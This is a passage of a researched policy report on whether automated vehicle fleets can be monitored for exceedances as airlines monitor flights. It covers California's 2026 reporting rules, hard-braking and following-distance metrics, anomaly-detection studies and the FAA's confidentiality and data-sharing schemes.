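The reports were also more useful for following one company than for comparing several. If a company kept the same routes, driver training and definition of a disengagement, a sudden rise in its count would be worth investigating. Airlines also set their own limits for exceedances, so raw counts would be a poor way to rank them too, but each airline mostly compares its own flights with one another. The problem with disengagements was partly that readers compared figures that companies had produced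 in different ways. The DMV could have required each company to publish its definition and to report necessary and precautionary takeovers separately. That would not have corrected for differences in routes, but it would have removed much of the confusion in the example above.

### Why the DMV changed its mind

The DMV first planned to expand disengagement reporting. Its April 2025 draft would have made the reports monthly and added hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. The public could comment until 9 June, and manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies spoke at a hearing in San Francisco the next day.

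The revised draft of December 2025 dropped disengagement reporting. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV accepted the argument that reporting system failures instead would focus on safety and avoid overreporting routine deactivations. In its final explanation, the agency said disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It said the new data would reflect how well the system performed, while disengagements also reflected operational decisions and cautious driving.

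This is a good reason to stop counting routine deactivations, which are almost useless for judging safety, but a weaker reason to stop counting precautionary takeovers. Nobody can tell from the count whether a driver who took over early prevented a crash or was too nervous. But if drivers repeatedly take over at the same junction, somebody should investigate it, even if each takeover was only a precaution.

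The DMV describes a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a misjudgement does. For example, a car whose components all work might misread a road worker's hand signal and start to move before the test driver stops it. This was a disengagement under the old rule, but under the new one the company has to decide whether the misreading was a malfunction. The reporting form allows causes such as software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests a broad reading, but a company that wants a low count could argue for a narrow one.

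The final rule requires companies to report every system failure that led to a takeover. They can no longer leave one out on the grounds that a simulation predicts nothing bad would have happened without the takeover.

### The rules approved in April 2026

The California DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Its *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets out the duties for testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* sets out those for deployment. The new reports also cover commercial service, which the old ones did not.

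| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, Level 3 |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Miles in automated mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No regular report |
| Notices of noncompliance | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
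| Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |

A company that tests with a driver must report each time the driver took over because of a system failure. The report must give the date, time, coordinates and cause in words that a non-technical person can understand. In deployment, the same requirement applies to Level 3 vehicles. A Level 4 taxi in paid service has nobody on board who must be ready to take over, so its company files immobilisation reports instead.

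**Immobilisation reports** cover driverless vehicles that stop in a travel lane and need a person to get them moving or remove them. The company must state how long the vehicle was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. It must also say whether several of its vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of one another at the same time, which is a particular risk when a whole fleet runs the same software. The reports could reveal some of the patterns that the federal order misses, such as a fleet that keeps stopping in awkward places. But they would probably not include a taxi that blocks a lane for a minute and then drives on by itself.

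Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. Because there may be no driver, the officer can leave the notice with the vehicle's registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer must send the notice or the related information to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer marks the notice for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous, the manufacturer must send the notice itself within 24 hours.

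**Mileage.** Companies report the miles each vehicle drove in automated mode, and those with both testing permits report the miles under each permit separately. For private cars in deployment, manufacturers can leave out the vehicle identification number. They can also leave the date, time and location out of reports on system failures and immobilisations.

The final text still requires reports of hard braking, but companies must file them regularly only during testing. A company must report when the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the speed by 3 metres per second or more, on a road with a posted limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A car that slows from 35 to 28 miles per hour in six-tenths of a second would qualify. The report includes what the system identified as the reason for braking, how far away the object was and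 how fast the gap was closing.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a company applying to start commercial service to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months. The DMV had planned to ask driverless testing applicants that wanted to change their approved conditions to explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. It dropped this requirement because someone would have had to review the events by hand, though it can still ask about individual cases.

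Companies must send the California DMV the full crash report they prepare for NHTSA. The state also requires them to confirm when they had no crashes, a requirement NHTSA dropped in 2025. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, companies will still have to report to California under the order's June 2025 version.

The rules took effect on the day they were approved, according to *USA*, a regulatory notice from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Testing reports other than crash reports and notices became compulsory 120 days later, on 26 August 2026. At most one round of monthly reports was due by early October, which is too little to judge the new system. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so almost nine months of testing may be missing from both systems unless the DMV collects those data in another way.

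The deployment reports start with July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the rules took effect. The rules may change again. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or otherwise negate the rules.

### Which of the new measures resemble exceedances?

Hard braking is the closest match to an airline's tests. The state set a numerical limit in advance, the vehicle's own data show when the system crosses it, and the company must report the event even if nothing went wrong. Like many of the airline tests, the limit applies only under certain conditions, in this case on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The form also lets analysts separate different kinds of events. For example, if the system braked for "no recognized object", it may have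 reacted to something that wasn't there.

However, the braking rule counts only braking by the automated system. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian and the test driver slams on the brakes. The system did not brake, so there is no braking event to report. If the company decides that the failure to detect the pedestrian was not a malfunction, there is no system failure to report either. The old rule would have counted this takeover as a disengagement, and safety analysts would probably want to know about this kind of event most.

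Reports of system failures and immobilisations are closer to occurrence reporting, since a person usually has to step in before there is anything to report. In deployment, a company must report either one only after it receives notice of it, so a manufacturer that gets little data from privately owned cars may miss some. An immobilisation report includes how many minutes the vehicle was stationary, and the DMV could use that to set its own limit, such as five minutes in a travel lane.

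A traffic violation does cross a limit set in advance, since the law fixes the speed limit and the meaning of a red light. But the number of notices depends on how often a police officer sees a violation. If a taxi runs a red light at an empty junction, its recordings may show it clearly, but nobody has to issue a notice. The number of notices could also rise because officers have become more familiar with the form.

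The mileage reports supply the exposure figure that NHTSA does not collect. They do not solve the problem of the two invented fleets, though, because companies don't have to break down their mileage by road type. Companies give coordinates for each system failure, so the DMV can see whether failures cluster downtown, but it can't tell from the mileage reports alone whether that is because the vehicles do most of their driving there.

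The mismatch is worse for hard braking, because the events come only from roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, while the miles come from all roads. Suppose two test fleets each report 10 braking events in 100,000 miles, but one drives 80,000 of those miles on the faster roads and the other only 20,000. Both would average one event per 10,000 miles overall, but on the faster roads the first has one per 8,000 miles and the second has one per 2,000.

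None of the new reports resembles an airline's routine measurements. The DMV will receive reports of braking events that exceed the reporting threshold, but not the typical braking force on an ordinary trip. If a software update makes a test fleet brake slightly later everywhere, the company could see the change in its own telemetry well before the number of reportable events rises.

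## Can a vehicle fleet be monitored for exceedances as an airline is?

A vehicle fleet can, in principle, be monitored for exceedances as an airline is. An automated vehicle measures its own speed, position and braking many times a second, and software can compare those values with preset limits on every trip. Companies already do some of this internally, though they rarely publish the limits or the number of exceedances. The main difficulty is that many of the limits that matter on a street involve other people, such as the gap to a cyclist. The vehicle measures that gap only through its perception system, which the monitoring is also supposed to check.

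### What the vehicles record and send

According to Waymo's privacy policy, its vehicles carry cameras, microphones, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The company has explained in some detail what it does with its driving data. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software or expands its service. In a blog post about the paper, *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo claims that no other developer had published its safety process in this much detail.

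Several of the criteria resemble an airline's tests. For traffic rules, Waymo estimates how often its vehicles break a rule per mile, or how often they comply per encounter, and compares the result with a target. It does the same for vehicles that stop in the wrong place, drive too slowly or get stranded. Another criterion compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions and near collisions with simulations of how they could have turned out.

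After Waymo releases software, a field safety team watches for new hazards and can suspend part or all of the service. Waymo also compares each release with the previous one on a set of frequently measured indicators, much as an airline uses routine measurements.

Waymo also has a procedure for acting on the results. Each method has an owner who reports on it, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board approves both the targets and the release. The board can limit how many miles the fleet may drive and divide those miles among cities. Favarò and colleagues mention that a single event has been enough to block a deployment.

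The paper omits the targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. It also doesn't specify which signals the vehicles upload, how often, or how long Waymo keeps the data. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Waymo examines every trip, as an airline examines every flight, or mainly the trips where something triggered a recording.

A company can collect basic driving values continuously but has to be more selective about video because of its size. A vehicle that stored 100 values, such as speed and steering angle, ten times a second at four bytes each would produce only about 14 megabytes an hour, which it could easily send over a mobile network. Ten cameras at 5 megabits per second each would produce more than 22 gigabytes an hour. By comparison, *Data-Driven Safety* (Oza and Stephens, 2021) puts the raw data from a modern airliner at nearly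 one gigabyte per flight. If the company saves video only after hard braking or a collision, it will have no pictures of a pedestrian whom the vehicle passed too closely without braking.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system in private cars. It gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, in which the system brings the car to a safe state because it can't continue and the driver hasn't taken over. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, preset criteria determine when to shut the system down there. The search for clusters resembles airline monitoring, but here the data start with an event, which depends on the system detecting a problem. The paper says BMW's system is performing within expected norms in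 the field but gives no figures.

### Limits that software could check

The simplest test is whether a vehicle left its operational design domain (ODD). The company lists the permitted range of each condition, and the software flags every moment when the system is engaged and at least one condition is out of range:

exceedance = system engaged AND (outside the mapped area OR speed above the maximum OR rainfall above the maximum OR ...)

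The software must apply the limits in force on the day of each trip. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the California DMV approved a larger ODD for its commercial service on 21 November 2025. A route outside the old area could have been an exceedance on 20 November but permissible on 22 November. A drop in ODD exits after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that the driving has improved.

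To detect speeding, the software subtracts the legal limit from the vehicle's speed. A practical rule might flag an excess of more than 5 miles per hour that lasts at least three seconds, so that brief fluctuations don't count. The result is reliable only if the vehicle has the correct limit. If roadworks have lowered the limit from 35 to 25 miles per hour and the vehicle missed the sign, the log will show a speed of 34 as legal.

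Hard braking is measured as the drop in speed divided by the time it took. California's new reports use a threshold of 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), held for at least half a second. The measurement is reliable because it depends on the vehicle's own wheels, but it doesn't show why the vehicle braked. A vehicle may brake hard because a child ran into the road, because it detected a stopped car too late, or because it reacted to a shadow.

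Time to collision shows how long two road users have before they meet if neither changes speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose an automated vehicle is 15 metres behind a slower car and closing at 10 metres per second. It has 1.5 seconds. The constant braking it needs to avoid contact, if the car ahead keeps a steady speed, is

braking needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) = 100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 m/s²

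That braking is firm but well within what a car can do. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) classes braking between 2 and 5 m/s² as moderate risk. If the vehicle waits half a second, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and it needs to brake at 5 m/s². If it waits a full second, it needs 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Under California's limit, prompt braking would not be reportable, but braking after a 0.6-second delay would be, at 5.6 m/s², if the road's speed limit was at least 35 miles per hour.

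A limit on time to collision alone would treat very different situations as equal:

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping up to a queue | 4.5 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| The slower car above | 15 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| Stopped traffic on a fast road | 37.5 m | 25 m/s | 1.5 s | 8.3 m/s² |

Software can distinguish ordinary driving from a near-crash by checking the braking needed as well as the time available, much as an airline's composite tests combine speed with the phase of flight.

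Neither formula catches tailgating. A vehicle that follows 15 metres behind another at 30 metres per second, with both at the same speed, has no closing speed and so no time to collision. A minimum distance does catch it, but a fixed distance would be too strict in a car park and too lenient on a motorway. One solution is to divide the gap by the vehicle's own speed, which in this case gives a following time of half a second. Another is to calculate the distance needed to stop. For a stationary obstacle, the BMW paper uses

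safe distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + speed × reaction delay + margin for control error

with braking of 7 m/s². At 20 metres per second, with an assumed delay of half a second and a margin of 1 metre, the safe distance is about 40 metres.

For violations of traffic rules, the choice of exposure measure matters as much as the limit. A fleet that runs 10 stop signs in a million miles failed at one in 20,000 if it met 200,000 of them, but at one in 500 if it drove mostly on motorways and met only 5,000. This is a good reason for Waymo to use success rates per encounter for some rules. Monitoring also requires translating the law into a test. "Stop" can be defined as reaching a speed of zero before the line, but "yield" requires a judgement about whether the other driver had to slow down.

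### Formal models and safety cases

Vehicle makers don't have an agreed equivalent of the stabilised-approach criteria, but several schemes could help them write one. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the supplier Mobileye published in 2017, defines a minimum following distance from worst-case assumptions:

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

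Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle and u that of the front one. The rear vehicle takes time ρ to respond and might accelerate at up to α during that time. It then brakes at b or more, and the front vehicle brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility.

Whether a gap counts as an exceedance depends heavily on the values assumed in the formula. With a rear vehicle at 20 metres per second, a front vehicle at 10, a response time of half a second, α of 2 m/s² and B of 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 59 metres if the rear vehicle is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², but 35.5 metres if it is assumed to brake at 7 m/s². A gap of 45 metres would therefore be an exceedance for a company that assumes the lower figure and normal driving for one that assumes the higher, although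 both use the same formula. The 15-metre gap in the worked case would be too short under either assumption.

A short gap is also not always the automated vehicle's fault, because another driver can cut in and instantly reduce the distance below the minimum. RSS then requires the automated vehicle, once the response time has passed, to brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. A fair test would flag a failure to brake as required and record the cut-in separately. Otherwise, a fleet in heavy traffic would produce thousands of exceedances that mainly measure how other people drive.

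IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists what such models should make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might walk, but leaves the values to the company. It doesn't provide a shared limit, but regulators could use it to make companies disclose their assumptions in a common form, which would at least show why two companies count different numbers of exceedances.

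UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, instead calls for the company to write a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a threshold, that tests whether a claim in this argument remains true once the vehicles are on the road.

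Suppose a company claims that its system fails to notice a stopped vehicle within 60 metres at most once in 100,000 encounters. After 400,000 encounters, the company should expect no more than about four failures. If it finds 12, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody was hurt, and the company must fix the system or revise its safety argument. Breaching an indicator like this failure rate undermines the company's reasons for releasing the vehicle, whereas an ordinary exceedance concerns how a vehicle drove on one trip. Indicators can also cover maintenance or staff training, where no vehicle crosses a limit.

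UL 4600 is a weak basis for comparing companies because each writes its own safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the company must define "safe" and show that it has achieved it. A vehicle company writes both the claims and the tests, whereas airlines at least start from the aircraft's flight manual.

### Do these indicators predict crashes?

A leading indicator is useful only if it changes with crash risk. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested this for hard braking on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. The braking data came from Android Auto, Google's system for connecting phones to cars. They compared the number of hard-braking events per distance driven with ten years of police-reported crashes, adjusting for road type, ramps, the number of lanes and how much the road turned.

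Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. In the monthly data for September 2025, 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had a reported crash. The relationship between braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have a crash rate about 17 percent higher in Virginia but only 1.4 percent higher in California.

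Li and colleagues use a junction of two Bay Area freeways, US-101 and US-880, as an example. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate on California freeways. But in their California model, a 70-fold increase in hard braking is associated with only about 9 percent more crashes, while a segment with a ramp has about three and a half times the crash rate of one without. Hard braking helped to identify the junction as dangerous, but an engineer could have guessed that from a map of the ramps.

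The study also compared recent braking data with crashes going back years, so it shows that the same roads tend to have both, but not that a rise in hard braking comes before a rise in crashes. An airline-style programme needs evidence of that sequence because it watches for changes. The study did not compare drivers or software versions either.

Other research has a similar gap. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment* draws on a 30-day driving test with 3,374 near-crashes and one crash. One crash is too few to show which kinds of near-crash are the most dangerous. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) covers a fleet in Ireland whose 354 drivers drove 8.1 million kilometres in a year. Devices recorded harsh braking, harsh acceleration and speeding, and the drivers received feedback and quarterly coaching. This comes close to what an airline does, but the study predicts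 near misses, so it can't show whether fewer near misses meant fewer crashes. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) concludes that the literature generally supports using high-acceleration events, including hard braking, as a substitute for crashes.

All of these studies involved human drivers. Li and colleagues say near-crashes can stand in for crashes if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly correlated. Similar causes are plausible for human drivers, since a distraction that makes someone brake late may on another occasion make them brake too late to avoid a crash. But an automated system might brake hard because it detected an object that wasn't there, and that error has little to do with why it would hit a real one.

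Developers can also change the hard-braking count directly. A system that waits for more evidence before braking will brake for fewer phantom objects, but it will also react later to real ones. The BMW paper describes this trade-off with an example in which most of the delay before emergency braking comes from a filter needed to prevent false braking. If a company strengthened that filter, its hard-braking count might fall while its vehicles became more dangerous. Analysts should therefore separate false braking from late braking before interpreting the total.

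A company could test the indicators on its own fleet, but it would need a lot of driving. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and averages 2 crashes and 200 hard-braking events per million miles. It would have about 20 crashes, give or take 4 or 5 by chance, so the company could easily miss a 20 percent increase. It would have about 2,000 hard-braking events, give or take 45, so the same increase would be obvious. Because crashes are rare, hard braking is attractive as an early warning, but it also takes a long time to show that the warning is reliable. Pooling data from several fleets would help if they used the same definitions.

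### Where a stated domain helps and where it falls short

Software can determine in milliseconds whether a vehicle crossed the map boundary or exceeded the maximum speed set by the ODD. Weather limits are a little harder to check, since a rain gauge at the airport may be dry while a storm floods one street, but a company can still set a numerical limit and specify how to measure it. Favarò and colleagues note that the same permitted range of rainfall can involve different risks in different cities, which is one reason Waymo sets mileage limits for each city.

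A vehicle can stay inside its ODD and still drive badly. Suppose it is travelling at a permitted speed on a mapped street in clear weather when a fire engine approaches from behind with its siren on. The right response might be to pull over, to drive on to a wider part of the road, or to stay put because the engine is about to turn. A rule such as "stop within five seconds of hearing a siren" would flag a vehicle that sensibly moved 40 metres to let the engine through, but not one that stopped promptly in the only free lane. Software could identify every encounter with a siren and measure how long the engine was stationary behind the vehicle, but a person would have to review many of the cases.

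Perception errors are a more fundamental problem. An aircraft's most important limits concern its own state, such as airspeed and descent rate, which dedicated instruments measure. A vehicle can calculate time to collision and minimum distance only for objects it has detected. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, its log won't include the pedestrian, the gap or the closing speed. It also won't brake, so a trip on which it missed someone by half a metre looks the same in the log as a trip down an empty street.

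*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that UL 4600 requires a company to support its claims about perception with at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system missed) and false positives (objects it detected that weren't there). Finding a false negative requires a better account of what was on the street than the vehicle had at the time. People can label stored video, or more powerful software can reprocess it. Both methods need the raw recording of a moment that seemed uneventful, so a company should save random samples of driving as well as the seconds around a trigger.

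A vehicle can also check its sensors against one another. The simplified BMW design has separate radar, camera and lidar channels, and it brakes if at least two of the three request it. The software could log an exceedance whenever one channel detects an obstacle and another doesn't, even if the vehicle responded correctly. But sensors sometimes fail together. According to the BMW paper, radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

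In a hypothetical example, radar and lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object one time in a million. If lidar also misses half of the objects that radar misses, both will miss one object in 2,000, and there will be no disagreement to log unless the camera sees the object.

Bystanders sometimes notice events that a vehicle fails to detect. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes collecting safety concerns from employees, riders, suppliers and the public. Waymo could check each complaint against the vehicle's log, as an airline can check pilots' reports against its flight data. If a cyclist reported a close pass that did not appear in the log, that would be strong evidence of a perception error.

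### Events nobody thought to define

Every limit described so far depends on somebody having foreseen the problem. Oza and Stephens of NASA write that exceedances are effective at finding known safety issues but are not designed to find unknown ones. The usual alternative is anomaly detection, in which software learns what most flights look like and flags the ones that differ.

In a 2012 study, *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, Das, Li and colleagues at NASA and MIT tested both approaches on 25,519 landings at one European airport. They used only the last six nautical miles of each flight, and all the aircraft were of the same type. One detector, ClusterAD, aligned the flights by their moment of touchdown, grouped similar ones and flagged those that fitted no group. The other, MKAD, also used the order in which settings such as the autopilot modes changed.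 The researchers compared the results with the airline's most severe grade of exceedance.

| Method | Flights flagged | Also had a severe exceedance | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe exceedances | 729 | 729 | |
| ClusterAD, most unusual 10 percent | 2,539 | 220 | 73 |
| MKAD, most unusual 10 percent | 2,483 | 86 | 71 |

ClusterAD found three times as many of the severe exceedances as random selection would have, but still missed 70 percent of them. MKAD did barely better than chance. Either detector would be a poor replacement for exceedance monitoring, though MKAD could still be useful because the aim was to find problems that exceedance monitoring had missed.

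Some of the flagged flights were worrying. On one, the plane came in fast with unusual changes of power and pitch, and a reviewer thought the crew might have lost track of the aircraft's energy. On a shorter runway, an approach like that could lead to running off the end. The exceedance software recorded only minor deviations. Another crew made an automatic landing in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile, using one autopilot when the procedure required two. The exceedance software flagged that flight for its touchdown speed and flap setting, but MKAD flagged it because only one autopilot was in use.

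The detectors missed other risks. Neither flagged a landing with a high pitch rate and a risk of striking the tail. The exceedance software checked for high pitch rates, but the researchers hadn't given the detectors that measurement. The detectors can also miss a brief deviation in one value when dozens of others are normal. Some unusual flights were harmless, such as one in strong wind that triggered no exceedance.

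In *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, Oehling and Barry applied a similar idea to 1.2 million flights, using 60 features of the final approach. The airline's review pilots examined the 134 most unusual flights and judged 22 relevant to safety. The existing exceedance system had brought only 5 of those 22 to the reviewers' attention. The new cases included a full circle flown at low altitude on final approach, which the airline had no test for, and two unstable approaches on which several values were moderately bad but none was bad enough to prompt a review.

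About 16 percent of the outliers were relevant, compared with 23 percent of the exceedances that the airline normally reviewed. A recording fault caused 27 of the false alarms; without them, 21 percent of the outliers would have been relevant. Over the same period, the exceedance system found 1,982 relevant events, and anomaly detection added 17. Anomaly detection is a useful supplement for an airline that has already written its exceedance tests.

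Vehicle companies have more reason than airlines to look for the unexpected, because they have less experience of how their systems fail, but their data are harder to use. ClusterAD works best where flights follow a standard procedure and share a clear reference point such as touchdown. City trips have neither, and a street festival or a fallen branch will make a trip look unusual whether or not the vehicle handles it well. A company could come closer to an airline's conditions by comparing thousands of passes through the same junction, with the data aligned at the point where each vehicle reaches the stop line. The software would then flag the few vehicles that entered the junction unusually late or paused where others did not.

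Das and colleagues point out that if enough pilots make the same mistake, anomaly detection can no longer find it because it is no longer unusual. This limitation is likely to be worse for vehicles, because pilots differ from one another, whereas all the vehicles in a fleet may run the same software. If an update makes every vehicle stop half a metre into the same pedestrian crossing, a detector trained on that fleet will treat this as normal. The company could still find the error by comparing the new release with the previous one or with human drivers at the same crossing, or by checking against a preset limit for where a vehicle must stop.

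## Who besides the company sees the fleet data?

In the United States, usually nobody outside the company sees the record of an automated fleet's ordinary driving. NHTSA and the public see crash reports, and California also receives mileage figures and reports of some hard braking and a few other kinds of event. Airlines also restrict access to their recordings, but many give summaries to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and pool data with their competitors. They agreed only after the FAA accepted legal limits on how it could use the data. Carmakers have a pooling scheme modelled on the airlines', but so far it contains very little driving data.

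### Limits on punishment

Flight data can show that a pilot broke a rule. In 1995 the FAA started a voluntary trial of flight data monitoring. Airlines and pilot unions supported it, but said they would stop taking part unless a regulation prevented the agency from using the data against them. The FAA issued the regulation, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, in 2001.

In 2000, Congress told the FAA to propose a rule on using airline flight monitoring data in enforcement. The FAA's first draft ruled out punitive action but would have allowed remedial enforcement, which aims to correct a problem. Most commenters opposed this, and the FAA dropped it. Under the final rule, the agency will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

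To qualify, an airline needs FAA approval for a plan that describes how it will collect and analyse the data, correct problems and tell the agency about each correction. It must also supply aggregate data, such as the average maximum descent rate on approach for each aircraft type and airport. It does not have to hand over data from individual flights.

In a hypothetical case, a captain descends through 9,000 feet at 280 knots, though US rules generally limit aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet.

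| What the FAA has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The flight's data, which the airline chose to share | It can't use the data to penalise the captain or the airline. |
| The same data, and signs that the captain did it deliberately | It can use the data in an enforcement action. |
| A report from an FAA inspector who was in the cockpit | It can act on the report, because the rule protects only the programme's data. |
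| Aggregate data that show many fast descents, which the airline has ignored | It can withdraw its approval. Data the airline collects afterwards lose their protection. |

The FAA said it would use the aggregate trends to decide where to send its inspectors. An airline with a bad trend can therefore expect more scrutiny, even though the agency can't use the trend itself to fine it.

### Limits on disclosure

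The federal rule does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots, but agreements between airlines and pilot unions address this. The gatekeeper who links flights to crews is often a pilot the union has chosen, and can ask a crew what happened without naming them to managers. The FAA's circular also advises airlines to remove anything that identifies them before aggregate data leave their premises.

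The data needed separate protection from publication, because a promise not to fine anyone would not have stopped a journalist or a lawyer from requesting it under the Freedom of Information Act. Before 2003, airlines in approved programmes did not let even aggregate data leave their premises. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), which updates an order from 2003, protects flight data, pilots' identities, and the aggregate figures and corrections each airline reports.

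The confidentiality of airline data also has exceptions. The FAA may publish summaries that name no airline or pilot, to explain a policy change or warn others about a systemic problem. It may also name the airlines that have approved programmes and release information to support a case about a criminal or deliberate act. Voluntary safety reports from crews are protected separately, but the FAA's *Order 8000.82* (2003) excluded reports involving possible crimes or substance abuse.

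One commenter wanted the protection to cover any other data an airline included with its flight data. The FAA refused, because an airline could then hide unrelated information by attaching it. A similar scheme for vehicles would need the same limit, or a company could keep an embarrassing engineering report from the public by adding it to a voluntary submission.

### ASIAS

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has pooled data from US airlines since 2007. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, is the intermediary between the airlines and the FAA. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (2025) describes the original idea as running queries across anonymised data on the airlines' own servers. Each participant signs a memorandum that limits disclosure, and the programme's rules allow its information to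 be used only for safety, not for punishment.

In November 2020 the participants included 40 airlines, 130 corporate operators and five aircraft manufacturers. Analysts combine flight data with crews' reports, radar tracks and weather. For example, an airline can compare its rate of terrain warnings with the rate for all participants.

Those warnings led to one of the programme's best-known findings, which concerned the minimum altitudes to which controllers may direct aircraft in each area. These altitudes should keep aircraft clear of the ground, but the pooled data showed that several were badly designed, and the FAA revised them. An ASIAS leader said that no airline would have found the problem from its own data. He had an interest in saying so, but simple arithmetic supports the claim. If 20 airlines each get three warnings near the same airport in a year, each may blame chance or its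 crews, but 60 warnings in one place suggest a problem with the airspace.

Airlines define their events differently, and some told the FAA in 2000 that this would make pooling their data meaningless. The agency replied that the differences did not affect comparisons of one airline with itself, and that it had a statistical method to account for them when comparing different airlines. A vehicle scheme would face the same objection, since companies can reasonably choose different values for a safe following distance.

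Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board can also ask for ASIAS data under a November 2012 agreement. In return, the board gives ASIAS access to related data from its archive of crash-protected recorders, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But researchers and journalists have no comparable access, so outsiders must largely trust MITRE, the airlines and the FAA to find the important problems and act on them.

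### Would vehicle companies get the same terms?

NHTSA receives the crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. It publishes most of what it receives, apart from items a company has claimed as confidential. A company that writes a frank report therefore has to expect that its regulator, its competitors and the lawyers of people its vehicles have injured will read it.

The argument for confidentiality is that companies would share more data. Twelve airlines had monitoring programmes in 2001, and 40 were in ASIAS by 2020. These counts measure different things, and cheaper recorders probably helped too, so the growth doesn't prove that legal protection worked. The airlines' earlier refusal to let aggregate data leave their premises is better evidence that they cared about confidentiality, although they had a reason to exaggerate their reluctance while the FAA was writing the rule.

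This argument is fairly weak for crashes, because companies must report them anyway and other people often know they happened. It is stronger for events such as a vehicle reacting late to a cyclist who never noticed the danger. No federal rule requires companies to report such events, and outsiders could rarely discover them.

The argument for publication is that outsiders can check both the company and its regulator. ITS International reported that NHTSA cited transparency, accountability and public safety when it first released crash data in June 2022 and promised monthly updates. If NHTSA misses a cluster of crashes at one junction, a local researcher may find it. People who share the street with a driverless taxi also haven't agreed to take part in a test, so they have a stronger claim to the results than an airline's competitors have to its flight data.

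Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, writing for Waymo, point out that the federal crash reports lack mileage, which makes publishing them less useful. A company can fill the gap by publishing its own mileage, but it decides how much detail to release.

The FAA's promise is also hard to copy because it protects an airline and its employees but does not cover the aircraft's manufacturer. A robotaxi company is often both the operator and the developer of the driving software. If NHTSA promised never to use shared telemetry against such a company, the agency might have to argue for a recall without its best evidence of the defect.

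NHTSA could instead promise not to impose fines based on shared data but still use the data to require a correction, as the FAA proposed in 2000 and then dropped. Companies might object as the airlines did, since a recall is bad publicity even when the remedy is a software update. But a safety programme that prevented the regulator from getting a known defect fixed would be hard to justify.

The two kinds of disclosure can also coexist. Crash and mileage data could stay public, while an intermediary received the more sensitive exceedances and published combined results. That would preserve the existing outside checks and give companies a reason to share data that outsiders don't see now.

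### PARTS

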